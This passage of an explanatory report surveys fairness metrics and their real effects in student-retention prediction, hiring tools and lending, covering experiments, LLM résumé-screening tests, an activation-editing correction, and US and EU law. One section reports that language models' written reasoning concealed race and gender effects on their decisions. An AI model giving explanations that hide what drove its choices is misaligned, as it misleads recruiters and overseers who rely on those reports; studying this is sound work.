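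In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained models on three standard datasets, including COMPAS, with demographic parity as a constraint. The method performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and on the justification offered.

A transforming metric is not always better than a preserving one for a disadvantaged group. In the care-management case, demographic parity would have reduced the number of Black patients in the programme, and with an accurate label for illness a hospital would want to preserve the difference between groups. A transforming metric also changes only the decisions. A court could achieve demographic parity by detaining more white defendants, which would not help any Black defendant or change whom the police arrest. Chouldechova considers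 demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, although it is easier to defend in hiring or admissions.

### Who chooses in practice

ProPublica and Northpointe argued publicly about fairness metrics only after courts had started using the score. Many teams never choose a fairness metric during development. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports on interviews with people who build AI systems. Only a few used explicit fairness metrics. The rest were split almost evenly between those who measured fairness little or not at all and those who relied on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, instead. One participant said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". Accuracy is a poor substitute because it can miss disparities like the one ProPublica reported. In ProPublica's analysis, COMPAS ranked the risks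 of Black and white defendants about equally well.

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 proposed fairness metrics, of which more than 20 are in wide use. According to the research it reviews, specialists tend to pick popular metrics that are easy to calculate, or reuse whatever their organisation used last time. They often apply the same metric to sex, race and age without asking whether it suits each. Nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single metric.

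Specialists must also decide how large a gap to tolerate. Some borrow an American legal guideline under which one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80% of another's, and others allow a difference of up to 10 percentage points. These rules can give opposite results. If a firm hires 10% of one group and 5% of another, it passes the second rule because the difference is 5 points, but fails the first because the ratio is 50%.

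Software probably reinforces these habits. Luo and colleagues note that open-source toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn typically include only the common metrics that specialists already use. Employers' aims also matter. In the focus groups described in *Perceived Fairness of the Machine Learning Development Process* (2025), developers' idea of fairness included business constraints and goals, along with privacy and explanations to users.

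It is harder to tell whether developers' values, incentives or toolkits change which metric they choose. Interviews and focus groups record only what developers say about their work, and a popular metric in a toolkit may have been popular already or become popular because it was included. An experiment could test for these effects by giving developers the same task and randomly varying the default metric or the bonus for accuracy. Without such evidence, toolkits and incentives plausibly influence the choice, but the size of their influence is unknown.

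People who would be subject to a model's decisions choose differently from specialists. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a model that sorted loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. A researcher helped each participant individually to choose which characteristics mattered, match them with metrics and set the largest acceptable gap. Participants wanted to protect many characteristics that the law does not cover. They varied the metric with the context, generally set stricter limits than specialists, and sometimes preferred to design their own measure.

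The study shows that people can do this work with help, which is a good reason to stop treating it as purely technical. But the participants were not real bank applicants, and they didn't have to agree with each other. Strict limits on many characteristics may also be impossible to satisfy together, because correcting a model for one characteristic can make it worse for another. Preferences may also vary with the task. In an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment, cited by Luo and colleagues, participants had only three metrics to choose from and preferred the same one for every characteristic.

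Joint choice would require developers and affected people to settle such conflicts together. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes some earlier steps toward this. In one project, researchers held focus groups with the people whom a recommendation system is supposed to promote, collected their experiences of unfairness and designed metrics with them. In another, researchers interviewed 23 employees of the lending platform Kiva about fairness to lenders and borrowers, but did not involve the lenders or borrowers. In a third, researchers conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners to learn what support industry staff needed to build fairer systems. None of these projects tested whether a jointly chosen metric leads to better decisions. To find out, an institution would have to let affected people help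 set the metric and then follow what happened to the people the model assessed.

### A buyer without access to the model

An institution that buys a model may have even less choice than a developer. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues studied this problem in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The college uses a commercial platform to predict which new students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. Staff cannot change the algorithms the platform selects and see little of how it prepares the data.

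McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the commercial model either, so they trained a replica on the college's data and treated it as closed. They then applied six published methods that adjust a finished model's outputs, the option left to a buyer who cannot retrain the model. They tested these methods on 42,138 records that they had not used for training.

Two of the six corrections favoured international students, who already had more favourable predictions than domestic students. The first relabels borderline cases, and the second uses a substitute model to look for biased predictions and change them:

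| | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Relabelling borderline cases | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Changing predictions that seem biased | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |

A student was "missed" if the model predicted success but the student did not complete the programme. Both methods widened the gap in predictions from 16 percentage points to 20 or more. As the researchers implemented them, both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. The smallest group did have the lowest rate of favourable predictions for age and gender, but not for residency, where international students were the smaller group.

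McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to help the group with the lowest rate of favourable predictions instead. Relabelling now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose to 49.9%. The other method changed no predictions because it could act only on a minority.

A favourable prediction takes a student off the advisers' list, so the second correction left more than three quarters of the struggling international students without an early call. This hurt them only if the calls help, and McConvey and colleagues note that there is limited evidence that such programmes keep students enrolled. If the calls do help, the students with the most favourable predictions were the worst served even before the correction. A metric that treats every favourable prediction as a benefit would show them as the best served.

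Other corrections improved a fairness metric but made the predictions much less useful. One predicted success for nearly everybody, so the model correctly identified almost equal shares of successful women (99.8%) and successful men (99.5%). But it missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. Another brought groups close to demographic parity by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, that would mean about 100 students for each adviser. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a dashboard converge but the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse.

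The exact percentages may not apply to the commercial model, since nobody could compare its predictions with the replica's. The limits on the buyer are more general. The vendor's platform shapes the model before the college sees any output, and none of the six methods can replace a poor target. Here the target was the college's own definition of success, which groups students who transferred elsewhere or ran out of money with those who failed their courses.

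McConvey and colleagues recommend that colleges negotiate for more control before buying a model. Contracts could require vendors to disclose how they developed the model, provide for regular audits shared with student representatives, and give the college a right to have the model retrained when its circumstances change. They caution that a single college has little bargaining power in a concentrated market, and that a right to audit is of little use to a college that lacks the staff or the vendor's cooperation to carry one out.

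## Hiring tools: corrected models in employers' hands

An employer who buys screening software has much the same problem as the college in Ontario, because the vendor decides how to train and correct the model. But the employer's choices also matter. Recruiters can follow a corrected list of candidates, ignore it or pick from it selectively. If the software runs on a language model, the employer can also change its behavior by adding a few paragraphs about the company.

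### Do fairer rankings get more women chosen?

Freelance platforms show employers a ranked list of candidates. A fair-ranking algorithm reorders the list so that each group gets a set share of the places near the top. It doesn't change the training data, but it produces a list on which women rank higher, as a successfully corrected model might. Earlier researchers tested one such algorithm, Det-Greedy, at LinkedIn, but they judged it by business measures and did not examine who got hired.

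In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether such a list changes people's choices. They paid 1,079 Americans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to play the employer. Each participant saw three lists of candidates, one each for moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Every list had seven men and three women, all real candidates from the platform TaskRabbit. Participants saw how many tasks each candidate had completed, their reviews and their reliability, and picked four people in order of preference. The researchers gave every candidate a common white name to keep race out of the experiment.

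The order of the lists varied at random between participants. Some saw TaskRabbit's own ranking, which put most of the women in the bottom half. Others saw a random order or the Det-Greedy order, which put women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table gives women's share of the choices, which would be 30% if each woman were as likely to be chosen as each man.

| Job | Order of the list | Women among first choices | Women among all four choices |
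|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | TaskRabbit | 10.3% | 23.3% |
| | Random | 22.0% | 27.3% |
| | Fair ranking | 27.7% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | TaskRabbit | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| | Random | 22.3% | 30.5% |
| | Fair ranking | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | TaskRabbit | 20.7% | 28.5% |
| | Random | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| | Fair ranking | 27.8% | 32.9% |

Fair ranking helped women in all three jobs, mostly by making them the first choice more often, which matters a great deal if the customer hires only one person. Across all four choices, women's share rose by at most 5.2 percentage points, or about one more woman chosen for every five participants. Shuffling the list produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order.

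Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works less well where employers have a lasting preference for one sex, as they did for moving assistance. The table alone does not show this, because women gained most in moving assistance, though they also started furthest behind there and still had the lowest share afterwards. A second version of the experiment, in which the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and left everything else the same, gives better evidence. In one set of candidates, the minority had completed far fewer tasks than the majority. For moving jobs, fair ranking raised this minority's share of choices from 16.5% to 18.4% when they were women, and from 15.3% to 23.3% when they were men. For shopping, women gained more than men, by 6.1 points compared with 1.5.

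This fits the idea that employers accept a recommendation more readily when it matches their expectations of who does the job. The evidence is only suggestive, because each of these figures comes from about 60 participants and the experiment as a whole showed no significant difference in how much fair ranking helped underrepresented men and women.

Some participants applied their own fairness policies. About one in eight of the sampled written explanations mentioned trying to choose equal numbers of men and women. A few participants passed over one group for one job and made up for it in the next. Where women already had better records and participants chose them often, the ranking could correct little. For event staffing, it reduced the share of women chosen in that set from 49.2% to 46.9%.

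The participants spent about six minutes on the task and did not actually hire anyone. They had been told that the algorithm's ranking was based on full résumés they could not see, so they had good reason to trust it. An employer who interviews candidates has more information and more at stake, and might depart from the ranking more often.

### When recruiters follow the model

A later experiment reversed the arrangement by giving people a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations. Names and affinity group memberships indicated whether candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. Participants worked alone or with a simulated AI system that recommended candidates either with or without a racial preference.

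People chose candidates of every race at equal rates when they had no AI system or one that favoured no group. When the AI system favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. They were sometimes swayed even when they thought poorly of the recommendations. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

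This means that a vendor who removes a bias from a model may also remove it from many recruiters' decisions. But these participants showed no racial preference when they worked alone, so the experiment did not test whether a fair model would restrain a recruiter who has one. Sühr and colleagues come closer to testing this, and their results suggest that a fair model would restrain such a recruiter only partly. They also cite earlier work in which people given an algorithm's risk assessments followed them selectively, with unequal results for different groups.

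Both experiments used hired participants. Real recruiters are harder to study, because they often decide for themselves when to use the tool. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares the gender fairness of software recommendations, manual searches by recruiters, and the two combined. It treats the combination as two steps, in which a recruiter accepts or rejects the recommended candidates and then searches for others to add. A fair list could become unfair at either step. Recruiters consulted the recommendations for only some jobs, often depending on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. If the jobs in one group attract more women, a simple comparison of jobs with and without recommendations will mix that existing difference with the software's effect. An employer could avoid this by choosing at random which jobs come with recommendations.

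### Debiasing a language model before someone adapts it

A growing number of screening tools use language models, which first learn from enormous amounts of text in a stage called pretraining. A company then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for its own purpose. Developers once hoped to remove social bias during pretraining so that every product built on the model would be less biased.

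Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* whether reducing bias in a pretrained model makes it treat groups more equally after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models to predict people's occupations from online biographies, which resembles sorting candidates by job, and to recognise toxic comments. Reducing the bias beforehand made little difference. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining gaps between groups.

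A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own past hiring decisions can reintroduce its managers' double standard, no matter how well the model was corrected beforehand. Correcting the fine-tuning data may not be enough either. Steed and colleagues also found that simple changes to how often groups and labels appeared together in that data had little effect on a pretrained model, which had already learned its own associations.

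The models in that study are now old, and many employers no longer fine-tune models. Instead, they give a general-purpose model the résumé and written instructions, called a prompt. They can easily add an instruction to be fair, and in early tests such instructions seemed to work.

### Anti-bias prompts and a page about company culture

In the standard test for hiring discrimination, a researcher gives the model the same résumé twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans, and compares how often it recommends an interview. In earlier tests, simple instructions not to discriminate brought the difference close to zero. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests and then added material that an employer would naturally supply. This included the company's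 name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, and an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

Every test used the same four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and the results are averages across the four. In the simple test, four models with publicly available weights showed differences of less than about two points. With Meta's careers text, the difference for one of them, Mistral Small, grew to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed differences of 6 to 9 points.

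The difference favoured Black candidates over white ones and, usually by less, women over men. The researchers don't know what causes it. They tested one obvious explanation by deleting the phrases in Meta's text that praise diversity, and the difference remained about as large.

One also cannot assume that every hiring model leans this way. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that match résumés to job descriptions by comparing numerical summaries of the texts. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in only 11.1%. An employer who assumes which way a model is biased and compensates for it may make the bias worse.

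Small changes in procedure also affected the results. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed the racial difference with Meta's text, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The written reasoning never revealed the cause. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who read such explanations to check for discrimination would see sensible remarks about skills and experience.

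### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then tried a correction inside the model. At each stage of processing, a language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged activations over texts about white people and, separately, over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to race. The researchers found a direction for gender in the same way.

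For a single direction, the edit is

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, scaled to length one, and ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along *u*. The number *b* is halfway between the two groups' averages along *u*. If texts about white people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2 (invented figures), *b* is 3, and the edit sets every activation to 3 along *u* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit to every word and every layer.

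The edit brought the differences below 2.5 points in all the tests, and usually below 1. It also worked when the name did not indicate race but the résumé mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. Deleting names would not have helped there, just as deleting the sex column did not help Kamiran and Calders. A college may also suggest prestige or region, but the edit reduced the difference using a direction learned from other texts about race.

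The method lowered Mistral Small's score on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 percentage points and the smaller Gemma-3 model's by 3.7. In settings without bias, it changed the share of candidates accepted by at most 1.8 points. A cruder method, setting the direction to zero, had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

An employer can use this edit only with access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models usually keep to themselves. The tests also covered only two races and two genders, generally left out a detailed job description, and ended before a recruiter saw the model's recommendation. The commercial models have since had several successors, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The practical warning depends less on the model version. Text from the employer upset the earlier result, so testing a product with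 one prompt doesn't show a vendor how it will behave with its customers' prompts.

### Evaluation that depends on the context

Context-aware evaluation means testing a model on the task, users and conditions of its real use. Two proposals take this in different directions.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues, in *Bias in Language Models* (2024), call their tests RUTEd, short for "realistic use and tangible effects". A conventional test of gender stereotypes might have a model complete a short sentence about someone with a given occupation and count the pronouns. A RUTEd test asks for something a user might want, such as a bedtime story about a character with that occupation, and counts the pronouns in it. Other RUTEd tests asked for exercises for English learners and descriptions of imaginary customers. A developer who chose the least biased model on the conventional tests would have found the least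 biased one for these uses no more often than by chance.

A general bias score is a poor basis for buying a hiring tool. A realistic test for story writing may not be a good test for hiring either, because in hiring the harm is a missed interview and the relevant output is a decision. Each use needs its own test, which costs money, and someone has to decide which uses to include. Realism is also a matter of degree. When Karvonen and Marks added one page of company text to an established test, the result changed, and a full job description might change it again.

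The other proposal is that equal treatment may not always be right. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight sets of questions, 16,000 in all, to test whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. One example is the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that always treats the sexes alike will get it wrong. The questions also test whether a model draws distinctions where it shouldn't, since otherwise it could score well by always distinguishing between groups. Across ten models, the researchers found that the ability to distinguish between groups when appropriate is separate from what existing fairness tests measure, and that common ways of reducing bias can weaken it.

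Employers may need to take a protected trait into account when hiring. If a blind applicant asks for an accessible version of an online test, the law may require the employer to provide it, but a system that ignores disability will refuse the request. Editing a model's internal representations of race and gender might cause similar trouble in a tool that also answers candidates' questions, for instance about maternity leave. A general knowledge test would probably not reveal the problem.

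Deciding which distinctions are right is difficult. Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. Anyone can look up the answer to a factual question, but a benchmark for questions of value depends on somebody's moral view, as does the choice of a fairness metric. An employer could reasonably accept a test of facts and dispute a test of values.

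### What the law measures

American employment law has mostly focused on selection rates. The 80% guideline that some developers borrow is the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978. It treats a ratio below 80% between groups' selection rates as a warning sign. In the experiment with TaskRabbit candidates for moving assistance, women's chance of being among the four people chosen was 71% of men's under the platform's ranking and 93% under the fair one, so the reordering raised the ratio above the 80% threshold.

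Passing a selection-rate test does not prove equal treatment. Suppose a model that judges only qualifications would interview 40% of white applicants and 31% of Black applicants. If the model also gives Black applicants a preference that raises their interview rate by 9 percentage points, both groups have a rate of 40%. But a paired test would show that the model treats identical résumés differently by race, which American law also forbids. An employer needs to run paired tests as well as compare selection rates, which can reveal a barrier that affects a whole group.

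TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that on December 8, 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the rule is final. On the same day, the commission voted to drop a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforce, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). As with the Justice Department's opinion in June, the statute still stands, TrustList notes, so applicants can still sue. But they lose a familiar measure, and the public loses data that could show where to look for discrimination.

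Employers in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares groups by sex and race, using either their selection rates or the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark and does not require an audit by age or disability. The audit measures the tool's output, so it may not show that recruiters chose mostly men from a balanced list.

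Age and disability are central to the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Workday denies discriminating.

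The court ruled in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its tool, and in 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims. These include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd".

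These rulings let the case continue but do not establish that the software discriminated. If Mobley's account is right, though, fair recruiters could not have helped him, because they never saw his applications. Proving his claim will probably require records of how applicants of different ages and races fared across many employers. Applicants don't have those records, and each employer has only its own.

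The European Union's AI Act classes software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 10 requires developers to use representative data and state their assumptions about what the data measure. For a hiring model, that should mean explaining why a manager's rating is a fair measure of good work. Developers must also look for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a firm trains its next model on the people the last one selected.

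None of this legally applies to hiring tools yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for such systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A tool on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly, though tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged older product for years.

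Measuring data quality, like measuring a selection rate, reveals little about what recruiters do with a recommendation. The Act separately requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. The 2026 regulation also recognises that the actions of a system's users can cause bias. It allows employers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct such bias, but does not require them to look for it.

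## Lending: what fair decisions do to borrowers over time

Getting a job through a fairer hiring tool usually helps the applicant, but a loan can leave the borrower worse off, because defaulting makes it harder to borrow again. A lender that approves more people from a disadvantaged group may therefore hurt the group it is trying to help.

### One loan and two possible score changes

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that decides once whether to lend to each applicant. The applicant's credit score determines *ρ*, the chance of repayment. In their simulations, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change for a borrower is

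75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*) = 225*ρ* − 150

A borrower's average score change is zero when *ρ*, the chance of repaying, is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, and one with a 40% chance loses 60. Rejected applicants' scores don't change.

The effect on a whole group depends on how far down the list the bank goes. In this invented group of 100 people, the bank approves the safest applicants first:

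| Repayment chance of the next 20 people | Expected change for each of them | Approved so far | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 20 | +10.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | 40 | +12.0 |
| 50% | −37.5 | 60 | +4.5 |
| 40% | −60 | 80 | −7.5 |
| 20% | −105 | 100 | −28.5 |

The last two columns show how many people the bank approves and how the group's average score changes. Liu and colleagues call the relationship between them the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as newly approved borrowers have a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls. The group improves while the curve is above zero, stagnates where it crosses zero, here at about 67 approvals, and declines beyond that point.

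A bank interested only in profit would stop much earlier. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying, so it approves only the first 20. Approving 40 would raise the group's average score more, while approving 60 would still raise it, but by less than approving 20. Liu and colleagues prove that pure profit-seeking never lowers a group's average score if the bank needs a higher repayment chance to break even than the borrower does. That assumption is reasonable for most loans, since a bank can lose the sum it lent but earns only the interest.

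### How demographic parity can lead to too much lending

Under demographic parity, the bank picks the single approval rate for both groups that earns the most. Suppose group A makes up 82% of the population and the disadvantaged group B 18%. With defaults four times as costly as repayments are profitable, the bank stops lending when

0.82*ρ*(A) + 0.18*ρ*(B) = 0.80

where *ρ*(A) and *ρ*(B) are the repayment chances of the last person approved in each group. If the last borrower from A has an 88% chance, the last one from B has only a 44% chance, and the loan lowers that person's score by 52 points on average. With groups of equal size, the last borrower from B would have a 72% chance and could expect to gain 12 points. The danger is greatest for a small group, because the bank can cover its losses there with profits from a much larger one.

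Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, using the score distributions and repayment rates of Black and white Americans. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan. It did not when a default cost ten times that profit, because the bank was then so cautious with everyone that even an equal approval rate was fairly low. Neither equal opportunity nor pure profit-seeking lowered that average in either case.

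Equal opportunity is not always the safer rule. Liu and colleagues prove that each fairness rule can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and that in some populations equal opportunity does harm while demographic parity helps. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. If the profit-seeking bank already approves a larger share of good borrowers in that group than in the other, equalising the two rates may mean approving fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

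The case for lending more is stronger when a group's recorded chances of repaying are too low. A borrower with a recorded chance of 60% would lose 15 points on average if that figure were accurate, but would gain 19 on average if the true chance were 75%. As with reweighting, the right correction depends on whether the record is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a lending rule that doesn't compare groups. The bank could raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. In the invented group, it would approve 40 people if the lost profit stayed within that limit. This rule builds in outcome-based evaluation, and it works only if the bank knows how loans change people's scores.

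### When past decisions change who applies

Performativity occurs when a deployed model changes the population or behaviour it predicts, as when a bank's loans change its customers' credit scores. Lending can also change who applies, an effect that Liu and colleagues leave out. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that models both effects over many rounds.

The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth drawn from census income data in which men are richer. Each person has a fixed chance of default, which the lender cannot see. A repaid loan increases the borrower's wealth in proportion to the loan's size, while a default or a rejection leaves wealth unchanged. A group applies more often as its average wealth rises relative to the population's. Each approval also raises the group's application rate, but this increase shrinks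 by 86% with every unit of time. A group that gets few loans therefore applies less, and the lender learns less about it.

The lender learns by trial and error to maximise profit plus a fairness term. The weight on fairness rises while the lender misses its fairness target and falls once it meets it. Palit and colleagues measured fairness either by wealth, which they call equality of outcome, or by true positive rates, as in equal opportunity. For each, the lender tried to raise the sum of the two groups' figures, raise the lower one, or shrink the gap. These are average results from ten runs with a learning algorithm that takes applicants' reactions into account:

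| Aim besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Smaller gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Higher sum of true positive rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 |
| Raise the lower true positive rate | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Smaller wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Higher sum of average wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |
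| Raise the lower average wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

The lender that tried to shrink the wealth gap almost closed it and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. The lender that targeted the gap in true positive rates did hardly better than the one with no fairness aim. It met its target early, so the weight on fairness dropped to its minimum and the lender pursued profit from then on. Men started richer and so applied more. Over the whole simulation, they filed about four times as many applications as women and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked at 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%.

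Under the three versions of equal opportunity, 15 to 26% of each group never received a loan. Under the wealth-based rules, almost everyone received at least one, except for 6% of men when the lender maximised the sum of average wealth.

But measuring outcomes was not enough. Two of the three wealth-based rules left a larger wealth gap than having no fairness aim, with women's wealth growing seven to ten times as much as men's. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. When an ordinary algorithm that ignored applicants' reactions was set to shrink the wealth gap, it earned only 0.37 million and left an average gap of 745, which varied greatly between runs. Under all the other aims, it ended up approving nearly everyone who applied, but men's wealth still grew about ten times as much as women's because of differences in who applied.

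The simulator also understates the risk of generous lending. Because a default never reduces anyone's wealth, a loan to someone who will probably not repay it costs the lender money but cannot hurt the borrower, as Liu and colleagues warn such loans can. Lending to nearly everyone looks inclusive in Eutopia, but it could damage many people's credit if each default carried a 150-point penalty. Palit and colleagues offer the simulator as a way to compare lending rules, not as a recipe for fairness.

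Groups that start out equal may not stay equal. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models college admissions over generations for two identical groups, with a rule that treats equally qualified people alike. Gaps still arise by chance, especially in small populations, and can take a long time to fade. If the group that happens to be ahead gets even a slight extra advantage, for example from better-connected friends, the gap becomes permanent. An institution that achieves parity would therefore still need to keep checking for new gaps.

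### When fairness pays for itself

Eutopia's lender had to give up a third of its profit to close the wealth gap. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer rule can leave the lender no worse off in the end. They compare rules that minimise

(1 − *λ*) × lender's loss + *λ* × unfairness

for different values of *λ*, the weight on fairness. On existing data, raising *λ* makes lending fairer but never reduces the lender's loss. After the loans have changed people's scores, however, each rule faces a different population, and a rule with a higher *λ* may turn out better for both sides.

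The lender can gain from a first loan by learning who repays. Suppose a default costs five times the profit on a repaid loan, so the lender breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 83%. If an applicant at that level repays and their chance rises to 90% (an invented figure), the expected profit on the next loan is 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application at no cost. Approving applicants at or just below the break-even point therefore makes money later, as long as repaying makes them safer borrowers.

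Whether the lender gains overall depends on how unfairness is measured. If it is the rejection rate of the worse-treated group, raising the weight on fairness, *λ*, never lowers any group's approval rate. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that very small weights are then a mistake for both sides, provided that approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point costs the lender less later, on average, than rejecting them. If unfairness is the difference between the groups' rejection rates, the lender can also reduce it by approving fewer people from the better-treated group. The result then also requires that the lender's later gains on the disadvantaged group exceed its losses on the other group, and that the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other one.

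Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending with the 2003 credit scores, using the five-to-one costs and the same changes of +75 and −150, but also lowering rejected applicants' scores by 50 points. When unfairness was measured as the worse-treated group's rejection rate, for every *λ* below 0.19 some higher value was better for one side and no worse for the other. At 0.19, the lender's cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, while the cutoff for white applicants did not change. When unfairness was measured as the difference in rejection rates, a *λ* near 0.4 raised the cutoff for white applicants from about 600 to 700. White applicants were the large majority, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

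Which weights were a mistake also depended on how much repayment improved a score. Those below about 0.09 were a mistake when a repaid loan added 37.5 points, and the threshold rose to about 0.27 when it added 150.

In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) extend the argument to many rounds. They require the groups' average scores to end up close together and measure how much of the lender's profit this costs. In a single round it can cost nearly all of the profit, even if the groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds the cost can almost disappear if the lender also lends to people who lose it money now but whose scores are likely to rise. If a default loses the lender four times what a repayment earns, and scores change as they do in Liu and colleagues' work, these would be people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying.

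In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this investment policy narrowed the gap between groups and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit. When every loan changes a borrower's score, the proof requires that the selected borrowers rarely default and that each repayment cuts their chance of default by two thirds. The simulation did not meet the second condition, so the result may hold under weaker conditions than the proof requires. The lender must still be able to absorb the early losses, and it can recover those losses only if the borrowers return to it for later loans.

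### When a lender's gain hides falling credit

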